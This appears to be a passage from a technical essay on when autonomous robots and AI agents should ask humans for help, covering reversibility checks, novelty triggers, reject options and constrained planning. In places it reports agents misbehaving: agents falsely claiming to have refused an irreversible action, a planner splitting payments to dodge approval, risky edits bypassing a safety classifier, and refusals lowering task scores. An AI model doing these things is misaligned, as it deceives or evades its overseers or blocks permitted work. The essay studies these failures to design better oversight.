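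A person can also label the states from which a robot cannot recover alone. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots to recognise when they were stuck, for instance after pushing an object off a table, and to call someone. Once the object is on the floor, the robot cannot recover alone from any later state. The person can therefore find the moment it fell by checking the middle of the recording and halving the remaining stretch each time, so 30,000 steps need about 15 checks. On the harder tasks, the robots needed around 100 interventions in 3 million steps, up to 15 times fewer than with earlier methods. All of these states were "irreversible" only for the robot, since a person could pick the object up. The method is less suitable for harm that nobody can repair, because the robot still learns which states are irreversible by entering them.

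Recent work has turned to software agents, whose tools have documented effects. Before the agent acts, a program in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks whether the action can be undone. A person first records which tool reverses which, and what the reversal loses, such as a cancellation fee. The program then searches for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, scores each step from 0 to 1, and uses the lowest score for the whole sequence. It refuses any action that scores below 0.80 or, in a different setting, asks the user to confirm.

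The version that refuses raised average task scores in 8 of 18 combinations of language model and task type, and it often lowered the stronger models' scores. One small model improved from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, while a larger one fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the refusals prevented.

Waghmare and Sufi sort tools into five classes, from R0 for tools that only read data to R4 for tools that do things like send messages to outsiders. By default, their program asks for approval before any action in R2 or above. An action counts as fully restorable (R1) only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the agent can restore that state without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Sending a message fails the third condition once an outsider has read it, even if the agent then deletes it.

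Classification takes judgment even with written definitions. Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the original list, and 67 were stricter. Reversibility can also change after the action. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy erased whatever someone else had written in the meantime. *Revisable by Design* (2026), by contrast, treats the share of reversible actions in a task as fixed and known before the task starts.

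### Novelty

A system may also need a person when it faces a situation unlike any it has met before. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, treat novelty as distance. Their agent compares its current state with its past experience and asks a mentor for help if it finds nothing similar. They assume that knowledge carries over between similar states but becomes less reliable as the distance grows. The method therefore depends on how distance is measured. For example, a metal bowl may look much like a plastic one to a robot's camera, even though only the plastic one is safe in a microwave.

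ThriftyDAgger, the method behind the better result in the ring-threading study, measures disagreement instead. Hoque and colleagues train several copies of the robot's controller, each on a different sample of human demonstrations. The copies tend to agree in familiar situations and diverge in new ones, so the variance of their outputs serves as a measure of novelty. A separate network estimates risk, defined as 1 minus the (time-discounted) probability that the robot will finish the task. The robot calls a person if

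Novelty(s) > δ or Risk(s, a) > β

It takes back control only when its own proposed action is close to what the person is doing and the risk has dropped below a stricter threshold. This leads to fewer but longer interventions. Hoque and colleagues calculate the burden on the person as

burden = number of handovers × (time to switch + length of each intervention)

If switching takes 10 steps, ten interventions of 2 steps cost 120, whereas two interventions of 10 steps cost 40.

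In the ring-threading simulation, the robot trained with ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts on its own, compared with 57 for a robot trained under constant human supervision and 24 for one trained only on demonstrations. When the ThriftyDAgger robot could call for help, it succeeded in all 20 attempts. It succeeded in 12 of 20 without the novelty test and 18 of 20 without the risk test. Each test caught cases that the other missed, since a familiar situation, such as fitting the ring over the cylinder, can still be difficult.

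The thresholds are a problem if this method is meant to enforce a minimum of oversight. The user chooses a budget, such as help at 1% of time steps, and the program sets each threshold at the 99th percentile of the values seen so far. The robot therefore requests help at its most unusual moments, whether or not they are dangerous. Hoque and colleagues suggest a lower budget at night, when fewer operators are available. That makes sense if the operator is a helper, but the work doesn't become safer at night. To enforce a minimum, designers would have to set the thresholds according to the risk they are willing to accept, then hire enough people to respond.

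Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, start from an acceptable rate of failure. Their method, KnowNo, is for robots that plan with a language model:

1. The model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The program keeps every option whose confidence reaches a cut-off.
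4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

The cut-off comes from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. Ren and colleagues collect 400 example tasks with known answers and, for each one, subtract the model's confidence in the right option from 1. For a success rate of 85%, the basic formula takes the 341st smallest result (401 × 0.85, rounded up), and the cut-off is 1 minus this value. The right option reached the cut-off in at least 341 of the 400 examples, so it should reach it in at least 85% of new tasks of the same kind.

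If q̂ is 0.7, for instance, the cut-off is 0.3. A robot told to "place the bowl in the microwave" might give the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, in which case it keeps both options and asks for help. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidences are poorly calibrated, but the robot then asks more often. With GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, it needed help in 86% of kitchen tasks, compared with 67% for the main model.

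KnowNo reduced requests for help by 10 to 24% compared with simpler methods, but the robots still asked often. With a target success rate of 75%, a real robot arm sorting toy food completed 74% of its tasks, against 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of tasks. In the kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. The guarantee covers the choice of a plan, and assumes that the robot sees the objects correctly and can carry out the plan.

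The guarantee is also an average over all tasks. A robot that fails 15% of the time meets an 85% target even if its failures include every task involving a metal bowl. Because the new tasks must resemble the 400 examples, the guarantee is weakest in unfamiliar surroundings. KnowNo is better at detecting ambiguous instructions than novelty, and a designer worried about fires would still want microwaves on a list of things that require human oversight.

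### Cases the trigger misses

Any trigger that relies on judgment will sometimes fail to fire when it should. Anthropic's classifier shows how reducing false alarms can increase these misses. According to gu-log, its first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% in a set of 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far. The full classifier wrongly flagged only 0.4% but missed 17%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios found a miss rate of 81%. Many risky changes got through as file edits, which bypassed the classifier.

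One remedy is to treat anything unknown as dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi put every unrecognised tool in the strictest class, which leads to more questions whenever someone adds a tool. Another is to test the same case repeatedly. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, looks for cases that its classifier allows six times and blocks four times, because inconsistency usually means the instructions are too vague. Random audits of unflagged actions can reveal misses that nobody thought to test for.

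Designers also shouldn't rely on an agent's account of whether it stopped. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes agents that carried out an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Its tests therefore check the record of tool calls as well as the agent's final answer. A trigger placed between the agent and its tools can use the same record.

### Forbidden results from permitted steps

A minimum of oversight that checks each action separately can miss harm that comes from a combination of actions. Reading a customer's file may be allowed, and so may opening a web page, but an agent that does both could leak the file by putting its contents in the web address. Similarly, an agent that needs approval for payments above $1,000 could make ten payments of $999 without it.

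A planner can do this without malice. If it minimizes penalties, and asking for approval carries a penalty but splitting the payment doesn't, it will split the payment, just as the simulated car in Amherst avoided streets where its driver tended to intervene.

To prevent this, the trigger has to take into account what the agent did earlier. Waghmare and Sufi's program records whether an agent has read data during a session. If it has, any later action that could send data out moves to the strictest class, unless the destination is on an approved list. In the recorded runs, this rule would have triggered a request for human approval before all 29 traceable harmful actions, compared with 18 for the rule that ignores earlier actions. It added only nine requests over the 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 additional harmful actions were caught because the rule treats web pages as a possible route for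 leaks, so the result is little evidence of how well it would work on other kinds of sequence.

POLAR scores a whole sequence by its weakest step, so adding harmless steps cannot hide an irreversible one. But it doesn't add up small losses. Ten steps that each score 0.9 still score 0.9 together. For payments, the simplest remedy is to apply the limit to the daily total instead of to each transfer.

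### When the person refuses or is absent

A strict floor can make a task impossible, as with the car that needs approval for everything from a driver who always refuses. In planning theory, a policy is "proper" if it reaches a goal with probability 1 from every state, and the proof by Basich and colleagues shows that such a system has none. After each refusal, it is still in its starting state, *s₀*, whatever policy it follows. If each request costs *c*, the expected cost would have to satisfy

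V(s₀) = c + V(s₀)

which no finite number does.

More generally, if the person says yes with probability *p* each time, the system needs 1/*p* requests on average, at an average cost of *c*/*p*. This cost grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Someone who is asleep or out of radio contact has the same effect as someone who always refuses. Letting the person do the task by hand helps when they refuse, but not when they are absent.

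Giving the system a safe fallback solves the mathematical problem, because the system can then end at either its goal or the fallback. The designers also have to assign the fallback a cost. If a request costs 2 and has a one in ten chance of success, getting a yes costs 20 on average. The planner will give up without asking if the fallback costs 15, but will keep asking if it costs 50.

Repeated requests can defeat a minimum of human oversight. If a person mistakenly approves a dangerous request 5% of the time, a system that makes the request 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one approval. A refusal should therefore stand until the situation changes, and silence should count as a refusal. An approval must also apply only to the request it answered. POLAR's confirmation setting searches the user's recent messages for words of consent, so a "yes" to something else could let the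 action proceed.

Whether a fallback is safe depends on how long the wait may last. The Mars rover can wait only while its battery lasts, and a stopped robotaxi may be safe itself but block the street. A software agent can leave an email as a draft, but if it stops halfway through changing a database, the database may be unusable. Waghmare and Sufi allow a deployment to save the earlier state before such an action and treat the action as restorable. If the save fails, the action returns to its stricter class.

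The trigger also has to occur while the system can still use its fallback safely. A self-driving car behind a parked truck can stop and ask a person before pulling out, but once it is in the oncoming lane, it can't safely stop and wait for an answer. If a system has no safe way to wait, its designers can make it request approval before the manoeuvre begins, or have a person supervise throughout.

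## When do a cost and a minimum give the same behaviour?

A planner that minimizes cost behaves exactly like one required to meet a minimum level of human oversight if asking a human has the lower cost wherever the minimum applies, and if the planner's estimates are accurate enough to reflect this. Either condition can fail.

### The ask-or-act rule

Suppose an action fails with probability *p*, and a failure loses *L*. Asking a person costs *c*, and the person catches a share *r* of the failures in time. The expected costs are

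acting alone: p · L

asking first: c + (1 − r) · p · L

Asking is cheaper when

p · L · r > c

The car behind the parked truck followed this rule, with L = 1,000 and c = 2.

The system should therefore ask when *p* exceeds c/(r · L). If a question costs 5, a failure loses 10,000 and the person catches every error, the threshold is 0.05%. If the person catches only 60% of errors, the threshold rises to about 0.083%, because each question is less likely to prevent a failure. So a cost-minimizing planner consults a careless reviewer less often, whereas a regulator would probably want a better reviewer.

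The rule leaves out harmless actions that the person wrongly refuses. If that happens 5% of the time and each wrong refusal has a cost of 100, the expected cost of asking rises by almost 5 and the threshold roughly doubles.

### Chow's reject option

A program that classifies things, such as medical scans, faces the same choice if it has a "reject option", which lets it leave a case to someone else. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the best rule for using this option. If every mistake costs 1 and every rejection costs ε, the classifier should answer when its probability of error is below ε and reject when it is above. With ε = 0.1, it answers only when its answer is more than 90% likely to be correct. This is the ask-or-act rule with L = 1, r = 1 and c = ε.

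Often nobody can say what value ε should have. A hospital may know how many scans its radiologists can read in a day, but not how many minutes of their time a missed tumour is worth. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2023) compares Chow's model with two that don't need ε because they set a limit instead.

Suppose a system receives 100 cases in a day. If it handles them alone, 40 cases have an expected loss of 1 each, 30 have a loss of 4, 20 have a loss of 8, and 10 have a loss of 50. All three models can send the same 30 cases, those with losses of 8 or 50, to a person.

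| Model | What the designer sets | What the system then does | Setting that sends the same 30 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-based | A price for each rejection | Minimizes total expected cost | 5 |
| Bounded-improvement | A limit on the average loss of the cases it answers | Answers as many as it can | 160/70, or about 2.29 |
| Bounded-abstention | A minimum share of cases to answer | Minimizes the average loss of those cases | 70% |

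Franc and colleagues proved that in all three models, the best strategy is to accept cases whose expected loss is below some threshold and reject those above it. For cases exactly at the threshold, the system may have to choose at random. In the cost-based model, the threshold is the cost of rejecting a case. Franc and colleagues' proof allows for any losses, whereas Chow's 1970 paper treated all mistakes as equally bad.

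However, the thresholds match only for a given mix of cases. Suppose that on a foggy day 40 of 100 cases have an expected loss of 50 and the other 60 have an expected loss of 1. With a penalty of 5 for each case sent to a person, the system sends all 40 dangerous cases. If it must answer 70% of cases itself, it can send only 30, and the ten dangerous cases it keeps have a total expected loss of 500. The robots in the previous section also differed in this way, since KnowNo started from an acceptable rate of failure and ThriftyDAgger from a budget for human help.

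### Constraints on an average

A classifier makes separate decisions, whereas a car or software agent takes a series of steps that affect one another. The planning model used so far, with its states, actions, probabilities and costs, is a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a limit on the expected total of something else, such as harmful events or requests for help. Writing *D* for that total and *d* for the limit, the problem is to

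minimize V(π) subject to D(π) ≤ d

Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, describe the usual way to solve it, which is to move the limit into the objective with a number μ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

V(π) + μ · (D(π) − d), with μ ≥ 0

A larger multiplier μ penalizes a policy more for exceeding the limit. The solution is a policy and a value of μ such that changing either one alone would not improve its side of the problem. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, describes the multipliers as conversion factors that merge several objectives into one. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) interprets them as prices.

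In the example with 100 cases, suppose requests are free but the person can take at most 30 a day. One more review would prevent a loss of 4, and one fewer would add a loss of 8, so at any price between 4 and 8 per request, a planner sends the same 30 cases as it would under the limit. Similarly, if an organisation requires at least 60 reviews a day, a price between 1 and 4 will produce them, because the planner will then also send the 30 cases with an expected loss of 4.

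Such a penalty weight always exists if some policy stays within the limit by some margin and policies may choose at random. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves that the weight is also bounded. When the objective and the limited quantity both run from 0 to 1 and some policy stays within the limit by a margin of δ, the weight is at most 1/δ. For example, a margin of 0.1 means a weight of at most 10.

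### Rules that bind in every listed state

An average constraint lets safe cases make up for dangerous ones. If a company allows one unapproved deletion per thousand, an agent can delete ten databases without approval over 10,000 deletions, and the constraint doesn't determine which ten. An oversight floor would require approval for every deletion.

Formally, *D* would count the unapproved actions on the list and *d* would be 0. No policy can then go below the limit, so the 1/δ bound no longer applies. But a cost can reproduce a minimum in another way, by adding a penalty *K* whenever the system acts alone in a listed situation.

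For a single decision, any *K* above *c* is enough, however badly the planner estimates *p*, because the most it can save by not asking is the cost of the question. By contrast, the planner multiplies a penalty for failure by its estimate of *p*. If it puts the probability of failure at 0.01% and a question costs 5, the penalty has to exceed 50,000 before the planner asks, whereas a surcharge of 6 on acting alone is enough.

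Over many steps, *K* also has to exceed whatever else the planner could save by acting alone, including time. If each minute behind the truck adds 1 to the cost and *K* is 1,000, the car will pull out without approval once it expects to wait more than about 1,000 minutes. If the driver is never going to answer, no finite *K* will stop the car from pulling out.

Two results show when a finite penalty for harm is large enough to prevent it entirely. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) studies systems that can pass a point of no return, after which they fail within a limited time. For these systems, any penalty above a certain threshold gives the same behaviour as a strict ban on failure. The threshold depends on the longest possible time to failure, the rewards, and how heavily the system discounts the future.

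*The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI agent that can ask for help and a person who can oversee it, with a cost for each. In that model, the penalty for a violation has to exceed

(c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ) · η)

Here γ is the discount factor, and η is a lower limit on the discounted probability that an unsafe policy causes a violation. If the two costs add up to 10, γ is 0.99 and η is 1%, the penalty has to be above 100,000. If η is one in a million instead, the penalty has to be above a billion. Without a positive lower limit, the theorem doesn't guarantee that any finite penalty will work.

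### Ten irreversible actions

Suppose a software agent has to take ten irreversible actions. Each has a 1% chance of failing, and a failure causes a loss of 10,000, so the expected loss from acting alone is 100 per action. Asking a human costs 5 each time. A planner that knows these numbers asks before every action, just as it would if a minimum required it to.

Suppose the planner wrongly estimates the probability as 0.01%. The estimated expected loss is then 1 per action, which is less than the cost of a question, so the planner stops asking. Its true expected loss over the ten actions is 1,000. The table gives the expected totals for both probabilities.

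| True probability of failure | Acts alone | Floor, person catches every error | Floor, person catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 50 | 450 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50 | 54 |

Of the 450, questions account for 50 and missed errors for 400. The 60% is an assumption that a designer would need to replace with measurements from real reviewers. If the planner's low estimate is correct, the floor is wasteful, since each question costs 5 and prevents an expected loss of at most 1.

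The planner is unlikely to discover its mistake. Even if the true probability of failure is 1%, there is a 90% chance that all ten actions will succeed. The agent will then have saved 50, and its estimate will look right. But ten successes are far too little evidence to justify dropping the minimum. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the true figure was 1% should still think there is about a 9% chance.

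If only these two probabilities are possible and the person catches every error, requiring approval is worthwhile when the chance that the true figure is 1% exceeds about 4%. If the person catches only 60% of errors, the threshold rises to about 7%. A designer who is 90% confident in the planner's estimate would therefore still be right to require approval, because the remaining 10% is above both thresholds.

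### Where the equivalence breaks down

A planner that took this doubt into account would ask even without a floor. With a 5% chance that the true probability is 1%, its average estimate would be about 0.06%, just above the 0.05% threshold. The mistake in the example is therefore treating an uncertain estimate as exact.

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) proposes a classifier that uses this kind of doubt to decide when to abstain. It abstains when the cost of a rejection is less than its expected extra loss compared with an ideal predictor, one built with exact knowledge of how the data arise. It would not abstain on a fair coin toss, because more data would not help and a person could not predict the result either.

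But a system can also misjudge how much it doesn't know. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) therefore tests uncertainty estimates by how well they identify the cases where a model actually falls short. Basich and colleagues warn that initial testing may lead even cautious developers, too, to overestimate a system's competence.

Fumera and colleagues (2000) showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds* that Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate. They proposed a separate threshold for each class of data. An oversight floor is an extreme case of this approach, with the threshold set to zero for the listed classes so that the system asks a human regardless of its estimate.

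#### Losses without a known limit

The ask-or-act rule also needs a figure for *L*, the loss from a failure. If that loss could be anywhere from 10,000 to 1 million, the threshold in the example falls between 0.05% and 0.0005%. As *L* grows, the threshold approaches zero and the rule becomes "always ask". The rule then gives the same behaviour as an enforced minimum, but only if somebody enters a large enough value for *L*.

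Some losses also shouldn't be added to a running total. The planner in the example counts one failure the same as 2,000 avoided questions, so enough small savings make up for it. This makes sense for a lost shipment but not for a crash that kills the passenger. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. They replace the sum with the product of the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which later success cannot raise. With a 1% risk at each step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% over 10 steps, 37% over 100 and below 1% over 500.

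#### Policies that have to choose at random

Sometimes no price produces the required behaviour even when all the figures are correct. Szepesvári's simplest example works for oversight if *x* is the probability of asking, each question costs 1, and a rule requires *x* to be at least one half. With a multiplier μ that rewards asking, the planner minimizes

x + μ · (½ − x)

The planner never asks if μ is below 1 and always asks if μ is above 1. At exactly 1, every value of *x* gives the same total, so the planner might choose any other value instead of one half, the right answer.

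The same thing happens with the 100 cases if the person can take only 25. The planner should send the ten worst cases and 15 of the 20 with an expected loss of 8, but at a cost of 8 per case, sending all of those 20 gives the same expected total as sending none.

This causes trouble in training, where programs often adjust the penalty as they go. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. With standard methods, it kept switching between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. Their method damps these swings so that the final policy, not just the average over training, approaches the solution.

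The amount of randomness is usually small. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a policy with one average constraint has to choose at random in at most one state. Szepesvári still expects resistance in fields such as autonomous driving, because a random decision is hard to explain or take responsibility for. A minimum avoids this problem because the instruction is the same every time a listed situation comes up. Random audits are an exception because their randomness is deliberate.

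Systems based on neural networks add a difficulty, because the results about prices assume that designers can mix policies freely, which smooths out the trade-off between the objective and the limit. A network with fixed settings may not allow this. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which every fixed penalty either breaks the limit or satisfies it by more than required, which worsens the objective unnecessarily. Designers can't tell in advance whether a problem is of this kind without knowing the trade-off around the limit, and finding that means solving the constrained problem first.

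#### Values that people refuse to trade

A single cost function also assumes that any two things can be traded off at some rate. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions that preferences must meet before a single number can represent them. One of these is continuity. Suppose someone prefers a quick approved deletion to a slow approved one, and prefers both to an unapproved deletion. Continuity requires a break-even point, a level of risk at which they would be indifferent between the slow approved deletion and a gamble that usually gives the quick one but sometimes gives the unapproved one. Someone who rejects every such gamble, however small the risk, has no break-even point, so no finite cost for an unapproved deletion can represent their preferences.

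Average constraints conflict with another condition, independence, which requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. Suppose a company allows at most 5% of deletions to go unapproved. It prefers a slow method that leaves 4% unapproved to a fast one that leaves 8%, because the fast one breaks the limit. If a coin toss decides between using the chosen method and having every deletion approved, the average with the fast method falls to 4%, which is within the limit, so the company now prefers the fast method.

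One objection is that people make these trades all the time, whatever they say. Anyone who drives to work accepts some risk of killing a pedestrian. A floor also puts an implicit value on avoiding a failure. Paying 5 for a perfect reviewer to check an action that fails once in 10,000 times makes sense only if a failure costs at least 50,000. This is a good reason to work out what a floor implies before adopting it, but the objection is weaker when the floor is meant to give someone authority. A bank customer may want to approve every transfer even if there is no risk of fraud, and the harm prevented then doesn't measure what the approval is worth to them.

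### Prices and quantities

Economists have a similar debate about whether to tax pollution or cap it. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, showed that with perfect information the two are equivalent, because for every cap there is a price that leads to the same output. They differ only when the planner is uncertain, since a fixed price may then lead to the wrong quantity, and a fixed quantity to the wrong cost.

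A cost on human involvement works like a price, since the system decides how often to ask a human. Its typical error is too little review, as in the example where the agent's expected loss is 1,000. A minimum works like a quantity, and it tends to require review that costs more than it is worth, such as spending 50 to prevent an expected loss of 10.

Weitzman also derived a formula for which error is worse. Let *B″* measure how sharply the benefit of one more unit falls as output rises (it is negative), and let *C″* measure how sharply the cost of one more unit rises. With σ² for the variance of the planner's error about that cost, the advantage of a price over a quantity is approximately

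Δ = σ² · (B″ + C″) / (2 · C″²)

Setting a quantity is better than setting a price when benefits curve more sharply than costs. With σ² = 100, B″ = −4 and C″ = 1, the price is worse by 150. With B″ = −1 and C″ = 4, the price is better, but only by about 9. Weitzman concluded that a price can be disastrous far more often than a quantity can. His example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering the airlines to supply them is inefficient, but offering a price might bring too few planes.

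A dangerous manoeuvre is like the rescue, because a missing review can be much worse than an extra one. But the formula does not prove that a floor is better. Weitzman's producers know their own costs, or can discover them, and a price lets them use that knowledge, whereas the agent in the ten-action example is wrong about the risk, which determines the benefit of asking. Uncertainty about benefits drops out of the formula unless it is correlated with costs, so the formula does not account for the mistake that made the agent stop asking. Weitzman also assumes that costs and benefits curve smoothly in the right directions, and notes that otherwise there may be no price that leads to a given output.

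Weitzman's quantity is also a single total fixed in advance, whereas a minimum depends on the situation. His ideal instrument would be a schedule of instructions for every circumstance, which would remove the difference between prices and quantities, but he considered it too complicated to write. A list of triggers is a crude version of that schedule, and both require somebody to anticipate the circumstances.

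Two of his extensions carry over fairly well. Prices become more attractive when many producers have independent costs, because those with lower costs then produce more. If their costs move together, this advantage disappears and they act like a single producer. Similarly, cars running the same software may all underestimate the same risk, so a large fleet protects less against a wrong estimate than its size suggests.

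The other extension covers cases where costs and benefits rise together, which favours requiring a quantity. In a storm, a remote assistance centre has more calls than it can handle, so each review takes more staff time and also prevents more harm. If the company credits the centre with a fixed value per review, the centre will do fewer reviews during the storm. A required number of reviews would prevent this, provided the company has hired enough people to do them.

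## Can a learning system safely stop asking for help?

In the ten-action example, the agent stopped asking because its estimate of the risk was too low, and a run of successes would have made that estimate look right. A better learner might ask often at first, then less as it learns the task from the answers.

A system that learns by trial and error learns to avoid irreversible harm only after causing some. Researchers have therefore studied agents that learn from a mentor instead, and have worked out when such an agent can safely ask for help less often.

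### Learning from a mentor's answers

In the model that Plaut and colleagues proposed in 2024, an agent observes a situation *x* at each of *T* steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has a probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities across all steps.

The agent never observes μ, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback. A self-driving car that pulls out in fog without crashing, for example, still can't tell whether the chance of a crash was one in ten or one in a million.

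Plaut and colleagues measure the agent by its regret:

regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's chance

If the mentor has a 99% chance of succeeding and the agent has a 90% chance, the agent's regret is the difference, 0.09. Low regret is reassuring only if the mentor is safe. The paper suggests that it may be better not to use the system at all if no safe mentor exists.

The goal is for both the regret and the query rate to approach zero as the number of steps, *T*, grows. For example, an agent that asks √*T* questions asks at 10% of steps in a run of 100, but at only 0.1% in a run of a million.

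### When asking less leads to catastrophe

Their first theorem shows that if an agent's query rate falls to zero, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case. This means that in some environments the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one, even if the agent knows in advance every situation it will meet.

The proof constructs such an environment, in which situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk. Which one is safe varies between sections without a pattern, so the agent can't use an answer about one section to work out the safe action in another. If there are far more sections than questions, the agent has to guess in most sections.

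Suppose the agent takes a million steps, asks 1,000 questions and faces 10,000 sections. It never asks about at least 9,000 of them, and if it guesses wrong half the time in those sections, it makes about 450,000 wrong choices. In the proof's construction, with the steepness of the risk set to 1, each wrong choice has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average. Over all those wrong choices, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

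The proof works only with the right number of sections. The risk can only rise gradually from the edge of a section towards its middle, so narrow sections contain only tiny risks. With a million sections, the agent could guess wrong at every step and still have at least a 61% chance of getting through. The proof therefore uses more sections than questions but fewer than steps.

A mentor whose choices have no pattern is an extreme case. Drivers usually decide whether to overtake based on things like visibility and speed, so a learner can predict their choices. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, but it does not show that catastrophe is likely in an ordinary one.

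### When an agent can ask less

The second theorem is positive: both the regret and the query rate can approach zero if two conditions hold.

The first is that the mentor's policy is learnable, meaning that it belongs to a known set of sufficiently simple policies. One measure of a set's simplicity is its VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the set includes every possible combination of answers. For example, the set of rules "pass if you can see at least *d* metres ahead" has a VC dimension of 1. For any single distance, some of these rules allow passing and others forbid it, but no rule allows passing at 50 metres and forbids it at 100. In the patternless environment, the VC dimension equals the number of sections and grows without limit.

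If the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be somewhat random, because otherwise an adversary could keep choosing distances where the agent is unsure of the cut-off. A finite Littlestone dimension is a stricter condition. It limits the number of mistakes a learner makes even against such an adversary, provided the learner sees the right answer each time. The simple visibility rules don't meet this condition.

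The second condition is that advice carries over to similar situations. If π(x) is the mentor's action in situation *x*, then for some fixed number *L*

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · distance(x, x′)

With *L* = 0.01 per metre, using advice given for a road with 2 metres more visibility changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.02. The agent needs a measure of how far apart situations are, but not the value of *L*.

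Their algorithm combines two methods:

1. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight and draws one at random, so that policies with more weight come up more often. This policy proposes an action.
2. With a small fixed probability, the agent asks the mentor regardless of the situation and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
3. The agent finds the most similar situation in which the mentor gave the proposed action as an answer. If even that one is too different, it asks.
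4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The proof bounds the total harm by bounding the number of mistakes and the harm from each one. Lowering the weights keeps mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each because the agent acts alone only if the mentor chose the same action in a nearby situation. A thousand mistakes that each carry a one-in-a-million risk add up to a total risk of about 0.1%. The agent asks about unfamiliar situations less often over time because each answer also covers nearby situations.

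The random questions in step 2, however, continue at the same rate throughout the run, even in familiar situations. Designers lower the rate only when they plan a longer run, and they then also make the similarity check stricter. If they don't know how long the run will be, they can plan for a short one and double the planned length each time the run reaches it.

### Irreversible changes without a reset

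Agents usually have to do more than avoid catastrophe. In a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments where an action can make some states permanently unreachable and nobody resets the agent.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem illustrates the difficulty. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which without trying one or asking a mentor. The agent's regret is the gap between its rewards and those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell has high regret even if it acts as well as possible from then on.

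This loss of reward is provably at most *T* + 1 times the limit on the agent's added risk in the catastrophe model. If the limit is 0.001 over a million steps, the agent loses at most about 1,000 of a possible million units of reward.

The number of questions is a weakness. When *n* numbers describe each situation, the algorithm asks random questions at a rate of T^(−1/(2n+2)), which gives these figures:

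| Numbers describing a situation | Random questions over 1 million steps | Steps needed for a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% of steps | 100 million |
| 3 | 18% of steps | 10¹⁶ |
| 11 | 56% of steps | 10⁴⁸ |

The competence-aware planner used 11 features in the analysis of its two safety drivers, so the last row is plausible. Plaut and colleagues describe their bounds as "only barely sublinear" for large *n* and suggest starting with a set of recorded examples to reduce the number of questions.

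The algorithm also needs an exact measure of similarity, and existing novelty detectors can fall far short of one. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a test with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped over it and ran to the wall. They let the agent hand control to an expert, but some of the more sophisticated novelty detectors did no better than asking at random.

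One of the two best methods asked for help with a fixed probability at every step. This worked because running to the wall did no harm, so an agent still playing after a long time had probably gone wrong. By then it had had many chances to ask, but a car pulling out in front of a lorry wouldn't have that time.

When no mentor is available, an agent can abstain by taking a safe fallback. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied an agent that scores 0 if it abstains and at most 1 if it acts, but can lose any amount by acting. It starts with a policy that works well in familiar situations and whose results worsen only gradually as situations become less familiar. The agent acts within a limited region around the familiar situations, stops acting where the results are bad, and always abstains outside the region.

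The agent's average loss per step, compared with the best possible choices, approaches zero if the situations come from a fixed distribution. This guarantee is weaker than the one with a mentor, because the total loss can keep growing. If every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee even a vanishing average loss, since the agent would have to risk a huge loss to learn whether acting is worthwhile.

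### An agent that assumes the worst

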